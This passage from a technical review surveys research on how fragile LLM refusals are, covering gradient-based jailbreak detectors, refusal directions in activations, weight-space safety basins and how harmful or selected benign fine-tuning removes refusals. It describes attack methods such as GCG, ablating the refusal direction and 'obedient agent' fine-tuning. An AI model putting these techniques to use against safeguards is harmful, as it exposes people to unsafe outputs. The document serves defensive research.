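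Later tests give the boundary explanation some support. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG prompts. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, but 12% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as questions about bomb-shaped cakes, which one would expect to be near the boundary. However, *SelfGrader* (2026) reports false alarm rates on Vicuna 13B of 12.4% for prompts of this kind and 13.9% for a set of ordinary instructions, so nearness to the boundary can't be the only cause.

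Other detectors use gradients differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such safeguards, describes a successor called Token Highlighter, which computes a gradient for each token to find the tokens a jailbreak depends on. Another detector, GradSafe, takes gradients with respect to the model's weights and compares them with those of known unsafe prompts. When Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG to evade GradSafe, it caught only 12% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) found that GradSafe did much worse on real conversations than on synthetic ones, and that successful attacks spread over several turns were hard to tell from harmless chat.

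### Jailbreaks that are not nearby

Gradient Cuff examines the altered prompt, which a defender can see once it arrives. But a researcher forecasting how easily a model can be attacked has to measure around the original request, before knowing how an attacker will change it. Many jailbreaks, such as translations and long role-play scripts, produce prompts that are far from the original.

The model receives a prompt as a list of embeddings, one for each token. A GCG suffix keeps the request's embeddings and adds more at the end. Translating the request into Swedish replaces nearly all of them and usually changes their number, so there is no obvious way to subtract one prompt from the other. The slope at the original request describes the effect of changes too small to turn any token into a different one. It can still help an attacker, since GCG uses gradients to pick candidate tokens. But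 a gentle slope there is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the Swedish version.

Jailbreaks also shift the model's internal activations a long way. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that seven jailbreak methods push activations past a safety boundary, into a region where the model is less sensitive to harmful content. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks start out near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones in later layers. The shift isn't always complete. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, found that an earlier pattern of activations linked to refusal often persists even when an attack such as GCG suppresses the final refusal signal.

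Detectors based on slope have mixed results against jailbreaks that reword or disguise a request. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff did worst against AutoDAN's fluent rewordings, but it stopped every Base64 prompt and 81% of the translations. On Llama 2, its lowest refusal rate was 77%, against PAIR's rewordings, and it refused 94.6% of the translations. A model can refuse a prompt on some tries and answer it on others, however far that prompt is from the original request. So steepness at the altered prompt can help detect an attack even if steepness at the original prompt doesn't predict whether the attack will work.

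### The refusal direction

Activations, unlike tokens, can change continuously. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal. It points from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. According to the summary in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), adding this direction made the 13 open-weight chat models they tested refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful ones while preserving their general abilities.

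Later research found more than one such direction. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), refusal spans a multi-dimensional cone containing infinitely many directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that any one of several distinct directions is enough to control safety refusals, and that they work about equally well. The strength of the effect also varies by model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), pushing along a refusal direction raised refusals most in Llama models, less in Qwen and least in Gemma.

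If a few directions matter this much, worst-case sharpness should be much higher than average-case sharpness, because a random perturbation in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction.

### Random and directed changes

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) compared removing chosen directions with removing random ones. Removing one chosen direction raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 1% to 65%. Removing up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B did not change their refusal rates. But in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, while removing a single chosen direction raised it to about 80%.

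Adding a random push to a model's activations does more damage, but the pushes are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests, none of which the models answered without a push. With a push, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.6% on average and Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.8%, but the pushes were hardly local, at three quarters of the average activation's length for Llama and half for Qwen. Llama's rate also varied by subject, from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the size of the push, although its refusals may concern missing knowledge rather than harm. Moderate random pushes left at least 29 of 30 refusals intact, but when the push was longer than the activation, one of three random directions broke 16 of 30.

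Not all failures under random pushes come from accidentally moving along the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues also pushed along directions for harmless concepts, and the ones that broke refusals had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the steering vectors it studied, which are directions developers add to change a model's behavior, partly overlapped with the refusal direction.

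Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared random noise with noise that follows the gradient. They scaled both to the spread of the model's own activations, so neither was small. These are the attack success rates at each model's most vulnerable layer:

| Model | Random noise | Gradient-directed noise |
|---|---|---|
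| Qwen2.5 7B, safety-trained | 45% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base model | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 69% | 64% |

Following the gradient doubled the success rate on the safety-trained Llama but didn't help on its base model. With random noise, Gu and colleagues' success rate on the safety-trained Llama was about nine times what Korznikov and colleagues measured. Gu and colleagues used larger noise and reported the worst layer, while Korznikov and colleagues used the middle layer. The two teams also used different requests and judges. A sensitivity score for activations therefore means little without the size of the perturbation and where it was applied.

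In a later version of this work, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), Gu and colleagues report that even within one model, the most vulnerable layer can move after training meant to improve robustness. A developer who keeps checking the old layer would see an improvement that might not extend to the rest of the model. They also found that some requests are vulnerable at every layer. This suggests that sensitivity could help predict which requests a model will fail on, at least when the attacker can change activations.

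### From activations back to prompts

An attacker who can only write prompts can't push activations in any direction they like. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved, under assumptions they consider practical, that a pushed activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt produces. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they produce can't fill a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the ease of pushing activations as evidence that prompts can break a model. But the theorem rules out only exact matches, and a prompt that came very close might cause the same behavior. They searched for close matches on three open-weight models and found none, but they couldn't try every prompt.

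The two kinds of attack can still depend on the same safety margin. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studied developers' harmless uses of activation steering, such as making a model write in a fixed format. The steering moved the model's internal representations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones and shrank its safety margin. Jailbreaks then succeeded substantially more often, even when the attacker had access only to the prompt.

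If steepness along a refusal axis predicted vulnerability to jailbreaks, models that are easy to push along the axis should also be easy to break with prompts. Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, provide a small test. They shifted models' output scores, not their hidden activations, in equal steps along an axis from cautious to unrestricted behavior. One step took Gemma 3 12B from 34% to 98% compliance with harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B reached only 68.5% after five. (The starting rates seem to include a second intervention that weakens refusals.) On a different set of requests, they also compared three steps along the axis with a short run of GCG:

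| Model | Attack success, three steps along the axis | Attack success, GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 45% |

Llama was slightly easier to push along the axis, but GCG succeeded nine times as often on Qwen. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, though two models and one short attack aren't enough to settle the question.

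## How far can a model's weights move before it stops refusing?

How far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing depends almost entirely on the direction. Random changes can move the weights a long way before the model starts answering harmful requests, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove most refusals while moving the weights much less.

### Plotting a safety landscape

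The idea of a safety basin comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. A safety basin is a region of weights around a safety-trained model within which random changes leave its refusals intact. They plotted a model's safety landscape in four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ in weight space by picking a Gaussian random number for every weight.
2. Rescale the part of $d$ that belongs to each layer $i$ so that it is as long as the layer's own weights: $\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|$.
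3. Move the weights to $\theta+\alpha\hat d$ for a series of values of $\alpha$, positive and negative.
4. Give each altered model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate (ASR), counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

At $\alpha=0.1$, every layer has moved by a tenth of its own length. The second step therefore removes the effect of rescaling whole layers.

Peng and colleagues did this for the chat versions of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. In all four, ASR stayed near its original low level for some distance and then rose almost like a step. They found this surprising, since fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that a safety-trained model might be expected to sit on a sharp point, with worse behavior in every direction. The basin also appeared with another model as the judge and with a different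 set of harmful requests. Llama 2 13B had a wider basin than Llama 2 7B.

Outputs along one random direction show how a model can behave near the edge of the basin. At $\alpha=-0.25$, Llama 2 7B solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. At $\alpha=0.25$, it still refused to write the tutorial but could no longer solve the arithmetic problem. At $\pm0.5$, it wrote gibberish. So refusals can fail while the model can still solve problems, and the distance to failure can differ between opposite directions along the same line.

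Unlike its refusal behavior, Llama 2's scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually and sometimes peaked slightly away from the original weights.

### What VISAGE measures

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. With ASR as the measure of harm $S$, so that its maximum $S_{\max}$ is 100, the version for a single random direction is

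$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\big],\quad\text{subject to } S<S_{\max}.$$

They average the score over three random directions, after a test with eight showed that the average over three was close to the average over all eight. A higher score means a safer model.

Read literally, the condition at the end leaves out every point where the model refuses nothing. Suppose one model refuses everything up to $|\alpha|=0.1$ and nothing beyond that, while another refuses everything up to $|\alpha|=0.4$ and nothing beyond that. Both score 100, even though the second model's basin is four times as wide. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work. Later users have sometimes interpreted it differently. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a higher score as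 a sign that the model stays safe over a wider range of weight changes. It reports scores for Qwen2.5 7B of 21.1 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 28.8 with a defense called Vaccine.

VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often place before the user's text. Peng and colleagues computed the score with each model's default system prompt, with no system prompt, with one telling the model that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and with Llama 2's default prompt, which asks for safe and lawful answers.

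| Model | Default | None | Obedient agent | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | no default | 81.1 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the system prompt from the first Mistral model lowered its score by 53 points with no change to its weights. Two models, Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3, scored higher with their default prompts than with Llama 2's, although Peng and colleagues write that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in every model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete its system prompt, so a score measured with a protective prompt may be a poor guide to the safety of the model an attacker uses.

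### Did VISAGE predict fine-tuning damage?

Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a way to measure the risk of fine-tuning a model in advance. They tested this on two models, training each for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The attack success rates (ASR) below come from 520 harmful requests.

| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.3 | 73.3 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
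| ASR after 10 examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 examples | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 examples | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score did end up slightly safer each time. However, any measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly, and the ASR before fine-tuning ranked them correctly too, with no need to perturb the weights. The differences are also small compared with the damage. Ten examples were enough to make both models answer more than 85% of harmful requests. (Vicuna's score under its default prompt is 73.3 in this comparison and 77.4 in the comparison of system prompts, so the score itself is uncertain by several points.)

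Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. The attack success rate stayed at 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. A plot through the original Llama 2 and its two fine-tuned versions shows that training on the harmful examples alone moved the weights out of the basin, while training on the mixture kept them inside. They conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning stays within its basin. This is true by definition if the basin is the set of weights at which the model is safe. It would be a useful prediction if the basin were a ball whose radius was measured by moving the weights in random directions, but the claim is false under that definition.

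A problem they had with plotting hints at the reason. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the path fine-tuning takes, so projecting the path onto random directions shows almost none of the movement. They had to plot along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights instead, which nobody can draw until fine-tuning is over.

### Jailbreaks that need the exact weights

Peng and colleagues also tested the perturbed models with GCG and PAIR jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Jailbreaks that worked at the original weights often failed after small random changes to the weights. This happened with both Vicuna and Llama 2, but the evidence for Llama 2 is thin because the collection held only six prompts that had broken it, and only four of those worked again.

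A small change to the weights can disable a jailbreak while leaving ordinary refusals intact. One explanation is that attackers keep prompts that work on one particular set of weights, and some of these fail when the weights change slightly. Changing the weights at random before each answer might therefore be a simple defense, though Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could optimise a prompt against several perturbed models at once.

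### Why random steps are so mild

A short calculation shows how a model can survive large random changes and still be fragile. Suppose that a model has $n$ weights and sits at a minimum of its refusal loss. The loss has curvature $\lambda$ along $d$ sensitive directions and is flat along all the others. A random step of length $\eta$ spreads its squared length evenly over all $n$ directions, so on average only a share $d/n$ of it falls on the sensitive ones. An attacker can put the whole step there. The loss rises by about

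$$\text{random step: }\frac{\eta^2 d\lambda}{2n},\qquad\text{worst step: }\frac{\eta^2\lambda}{2}.$$

The worst step does $n/d$ times as much damage as a random step of the same length. For a model with 8 billion weights and ten sensitive directions, that is 800 million times as much. Since damage grows with the square of the distance, a random step has to be about 28,000 times as long to do the same damage.

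Real models are unlikely to be perfectly flat in the other directions. If each of those had a millionth of the curvature $\lambda$, together they would add about $8{,}000\lambda$ to the trace of the Hessian, compared with $10\lambda$ from the ten steep directions. The worst-case damage would then be about 1 million times the average damage from random changes to the weights, but almost all of that average would come from the gentle directions. Doubling the curvature of the ten steep directions would double the worst-case damage but raise the average by only about 0.1%, which is too little to detect with a few dozen samples.

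Trying more random directions hardly helps to find a steep one. With 8 billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and any particular steep direction is typically about 0.00001. A sample with a cosine of even 0.001 would be 89 standard deviations from the average.

Measurements along chosen directions fit this picture. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved Llama 2 7B's weights along two lines, one given by the difference between the safety-trained and base models and the other by the change that harmful fine-tuning produced. The model stayed safe over a much longer distance on the first line than on the second, so they describe the basin as narrow. They also argue that moves at right angles to the safety-training direction quickly destroy refusals. This can't be true of all such moves, because random changes are also nearly at right angles to that direction, and Peng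 and colleagues had shown that random changes are mostly harmless. In the *AsFT* measurements, the average cosine with the safety-training direction was 0.008 for random changes and 0.0006 for harmful fine-tuning. Both results would be explained if refusals break down quickly along only a few of the billions of possible directions.

### Random, fine-tuned and worst directions

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic comparison of directions in weight space in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, later revised and published as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They distinguish the "most-case" landscape, found along nearly all random directions, from the worst-case landscape, found along the most damaging direction. In their account, pretraining creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and later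 training creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety.

Along random directions, larger models had larger basins. For Qwen2.5 7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave refusals unchanged when each weight moves by a Gaussian random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support this conclusion. An attacker needs only one harmful direction, and the result still allows nearly a tenth of directions to be harmful.

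Unlike the steps of Peng and colleagues, the noise scale doesn't adjust to the size of each layer, so the same value can be mild for one model and severe for another. Chen and colleagues use scales from 0.003 to 0.03 in different parts of their paper. In one of their tests, coding ability collapsed near 0.006, so a model might keep refusing at 0.01 after it has lost much of its usefulness.

Along the worst direction, safety dropped abruptly in every model tested, even those with wide basins. Both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning fell between the random and worst directions. Adversarial fine-tuning came close to the worst and degraded the models quickly. This ordering makes sense because training steps follow gradients, which point in directions where the loss changes fast. A gradient from harmful examples points towards compliance, while one from arithmetic problems, for example, might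 have only a small component in that direction.

A wide basin is therefore better evidence that refusals will survive harmless fine-tuning than that they will survive an attack. But harmless training data might still happen to push the weights in a direction in which refusals fall off quickly, and the size of the basin doesn't predict whether it will.

### A guarantee from noisy weights

Chen and colleagues also prove that the most-case basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including an attack. The proof applies randomised smoothing, which earlier gave certificates for altered images, to weights. Let $S(\theta)$ be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and let $\bar S(\theta)$ be its average when someone adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

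$$\bar S(\theta')\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta)\big)-\frac{\|\theta'-\theta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as in the certificate for images. For example, suppose the noisy model refuses 99% of harmful requests. After a move of length $\sigma$ in any direction, it must still refuse at least 91%. The guarantee falls to 63% after a move of $2\sigma$ and 25% after $3\sigma$.

The theorem holds regardless of the curvature or how the attacker chooses the direction, which makes it much stronger than a correlation. But it covers only the requests that went into the score. As with images, it also protects only the average over noisy copies, not the fine-tuned model run without noise. That average has to be estimated by sampling, which adds some uncertainty.

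The bound is also extremely loose compared with the basin it starts from. At a noise scale of 0.003, a random change to 7 billion weights has a total length of $0.003\times\sqrt{7\text{ billion}}$, or about 251. Chen and colleagues compare the following distances:

| Distance in weight space | Length |
|---|---|
| Size of the most-case basin | about 251 |
| Movement when fine-tuning on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 0.071 |
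| Radius that the theorem guarantees | 0.01 |

The guaranteed radius is about 25,000 times smaller than the random change the model could tolerate. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights seven times the guaranteed radius, which is still 3,500 times less than that random change. An attack can therefore stay well within the distance that random changes suggest is safe.

The gap has the same cause as the gap between random and worst steps. Noise of scale $\sigma$ has a total length of $\sigma\sqrt n$ but moves the weights by only about $\sigma$ along any single direction. The theorem must hold even for a model whose refusals depend on one direction alone, and for such a model the bound can be exact. Guaranteeing a longer distance would require either more noise or further assumptions about the model. To cover a distance of 0.071, refusals would have to stay nearly perfect at a noise scale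 of about 0.02, but coding had already collapsed near 0.006. Chen and colleagues also propose a way to train models to tolerate more noise, and they use the same mathematics to connect weight noise with altered inputs.

### What a wide basin can forecast

Basin width should at least predict how a model responds to accidental damage that resembles random noise. Quantization is a good test, since developers routinely round weights to fewer bits to save memory. The results so far are mixed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some compressed versions, but never by more than 3 in one common 4-bit format. It also cites Razan and Shivam, who compared real 4-bit rounding errors with random weight noise and found that rounding caused more lost refusals than the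 noise predicted. Rounding errors depend on the weights, so they aren't random the way Gaussian noise is.

The floor of the basin may not be flat either. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that weight noise and quantization consistently raised ASR on Llama 3 8B, which had the highest VISAGE score of the four models Peng and colleagues scored. The two findings are compatible if ASR rises only a little inside the basin, but together they mean that a single score can hide early damage.

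A broader objection is that the basin is a product of yes-or-no scoring, which can produce a score that stays flat and then changes abruptly even while noise steadily reduces the margin. Razan and Shivam's comparison gives this some support, because rounding broke the refusals that were weakest beforehand.

Chen and colleagues consider this objection and still regard the basin as real, and other results give them some support. Multiple-choice questions also have right and wrong answers, yet Llama 2's scores on them changed gradually under random noise, so yes-or-no scoring doesn't always produce a basin. Basins also grow with model size when the scoring stays the same. And someone deploying a model usually cares whether it refuses, not how close it came to complying.

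This doesn't show that the margin stays constant inside the basin. If the margin falls steadily, the basin's width partly reflects how confidently the model refuses, which anyone can measure without changing the weights.

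## Why does a little fine-tuning remove refusals?

Curvature may be one reason why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Researchers have also proposed several other explanations, and each implies something different about which models or datasets should fail first. A sharpness measure is worth computing only if it predicts failures that these explanations don't.

### Harmful and harmless training data

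Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B and, through OpenAI's public service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the rates below count only answers with the worst score, 5. The rates before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

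| Training data | Passes over the data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on ten took five steps. Peng and colleagues' higher figure for Llama 2 counted any answer without a refusal phrase. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to call itself absolutely obedient and to start its answers by agreeing. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples.

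Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Training once on all of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples did much less damage than training on ten harmful examples. The gap between harmless and harmful data was even wider for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned that model on six datasets and then ran three automated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' average success rate rose from 18.8% to 20.4% after training on Alpaca, and to 21.7% after training on legal or cybersecurity data. After training on two harmful datasets, it reached 42.5% and 61.7%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 80 prompts, so the increases from harmless data amount to at most four prompts per attack.

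Newer models can also lose safety this way. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) gave Qwen-3.5-4B extra safety training, which lowered its harmfulness score from 0.43 to 0.35. Fine-tuning the model to classify film reviews then raised the score to 0.55, and fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it to 0.64.

### Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a little fine-tuning removes refusals because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The chat version of Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer starts like that, even a model without safety training tends to continue safely. When the researchers forced the base version of Llama 2 to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers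 fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing the chat version to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful answers to 42.1%.

This would explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A harmful training example begins with tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns very low probability, so the loss and its gradient are largest there. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

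They then tested the explanation by adding a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged later ones. The final ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. With the weak penalty on every token it was 86.2%, so protecting the opening made the difference. (The penalty is no defense against someone who has the weights and can simply leave it out.)

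If this explanation is right, models whose safety training reaches further into the answer should keep refusing after more fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Forcing the retrained model to begin its answer with five harmful tokens worked only 2.8% of the time. Fine-tuning it on SAMSum, a harmless set of chat summaries, raised the ASR to only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. Shallow safety training therefore seems to account for most of the damage from this harmless dataset, but much less of the damage from harmful data.

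Later work has made refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including far into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer exposed a clear internal signal of harm, even deep into the answer, and that the signal grew clearer as the answer got longer. Refusals may therefore be shallow even when the model detects harm, because detection is only weakly linked to stopping.

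### A small share of the weights

Refusals might also be fragile because few weights support them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much each weight $w$ matters to a behavior by

$$I(w)=\Big|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big|,$$

averaged over examples of that behavior. This is a straight-line forecast of how much the loss $L$ would change if someone set the weight to zero. They scored every weight once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then removed those that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama 2 7B's chat version raised the ASR from 0% to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing the top-scoring weights for refusals without sparing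 the useful ones cut accuracy to about 35%.

Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest measuring brittleness by the share of weights that are critical to safety, reasoning that a model with a smaller share should be easier to break. They tested only two sizes of Llama 2, too few to check this. The explanation also implies that freezing the critical weights should protect a model during fine-tuning, but the evidence is mostly against this. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama 2 gave no refusal phrase in 94% of its answers to harmful requests. Freezing the 67% of weights that mattered most for safety reduced this only to 89%. With ten examples, the same freeze helped more, cutting the rate from 53% to 23%. Fine-tuning may remove refusals by changing the weights that aren't frozen, in which case the number of critical weights would be a weak predictor of how long refusals last.

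Jain and colleagues also describe safety training as a small change. In their experiments, it slightly altered the weights of the model's feed-forward layers so that harmful requests moved towards the null space of those weights, meaning the inputs that the weights turn into zero. Safe requests were processed much as before. They used this to explain jailbreaks, but it also suggests that fine-tuning removes refusals simply by reversing the small change. If so, models with a larger change should resist fine-tuning for longer, and harmful fine-tuning should move the weights back towards their values before safety training.

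In Llama 2, Yang and colleagues found a cosine close to zero between the direction of harmful fine-tuning and the direction of safety training. If fine-tuning simply reversed safety training, the cosine would be near −1. However, their safety training direction includes every difference between the chat model and the base model, so the measurement could miss a reversal of the safety part alone.

### Harmless examples that push towards compliance

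Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the worst ones by comparing gradients. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the average for the same requests with safe answers. They ranked examples by

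$$\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle .$$

If the margin is the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the harmful one, a small step of gradient descent on $z$ lowers the margin by the learning rate times this score. (He and colleagues first scaled the gradients to equal length, so their score reflects only direction.) The method therefore predicts the damage from the margin's slope alone.

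They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples at a time and measured the ASR, which was 0% beforehand:

| Source of the 100 examples | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |

Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, which gave a rate of 65.8%. Many of the highest-scoring examples were lists or calculations. Rewriting the answers to random examples as lists raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, perhaps because the model learned to start with "1." instead of a refusal. Examples chosen with Llama 2 7B also weakened refusals in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B more than random examples did.

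The ranking worked only when it used both the harmful data and the safe answers. When He and colleagues left out the safe answers, fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring Dolly examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.9%, compared with 4.9% for the highest-scoring examples, even though the highest-scoring ones most resembled the harmful data.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, used only harmless examples and scored each by the squared length of its gradient, ignoring direction. Over 90% of the top examples had very short answers, which fits the idea that damage concentrates in the first few tokens. Models trained on them also gave short answers, so the researchers added a term to the score that favors longer ones. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, fine-tuning on 100 of the resulting Dolly examples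 raised Llama 2 7B's score to 3.71, compared with 1.21 for random examples and 3.40 for the method of He and colleagues. If the length of a gradient predicts damage as well as its direction does, resemblance to harmful data can't fully explain the damage.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that refusals fail when the new training data resemble the data used for safety training. The researchers safety-trained Llama 2 base models on the examples most or least similar to a later task, then fine-tuned them on that task. The difference was largest when the 13B model received 1,000 safety examples and then 100 harmful ones. It gave harmful answers 89.3% of the time if the safety examples had been similar to the harmful ones and 77.7% if they had been dissimilar. With 5,000 safety examples and fine-tuning on SAMSum, its rates were 80.3% and 70.0%.

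Most differences were smaller. For the 7B model trained on Alpaca, the rates were 44.7% and 39.7% with 5,000 safety examples, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 300 test prompts. When the 7B model trained on the 100 harmful examples instead, the order reversed, at 67.0% and 69.7%. The amount of safety data often mattered more. Using all 7,700 or so safety examples lowered the 7B model's rate after Alpaca to 32.3%, and the 13B model's rate after SAMSum to 53.3%. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* also found that 100 examples from one tight cluster of list questions did more damage than the examples most similar to harmful ones, so a narrow dataset may be risky even if it doesn't resemble harmful data.

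### Learning rate and warm-up

Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give very different results under different training settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca generally damaged safety more with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Guan and colleagues also found that harm increased with the learning rate before leveling off.

Qi, Panda and colleagues provide the clearest test. They added a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs gradually over the first ten steps, and changed nothing else:

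| Training data for Llama 2 7B | ASR without warm-up | ASR with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries (SQL) | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 "obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

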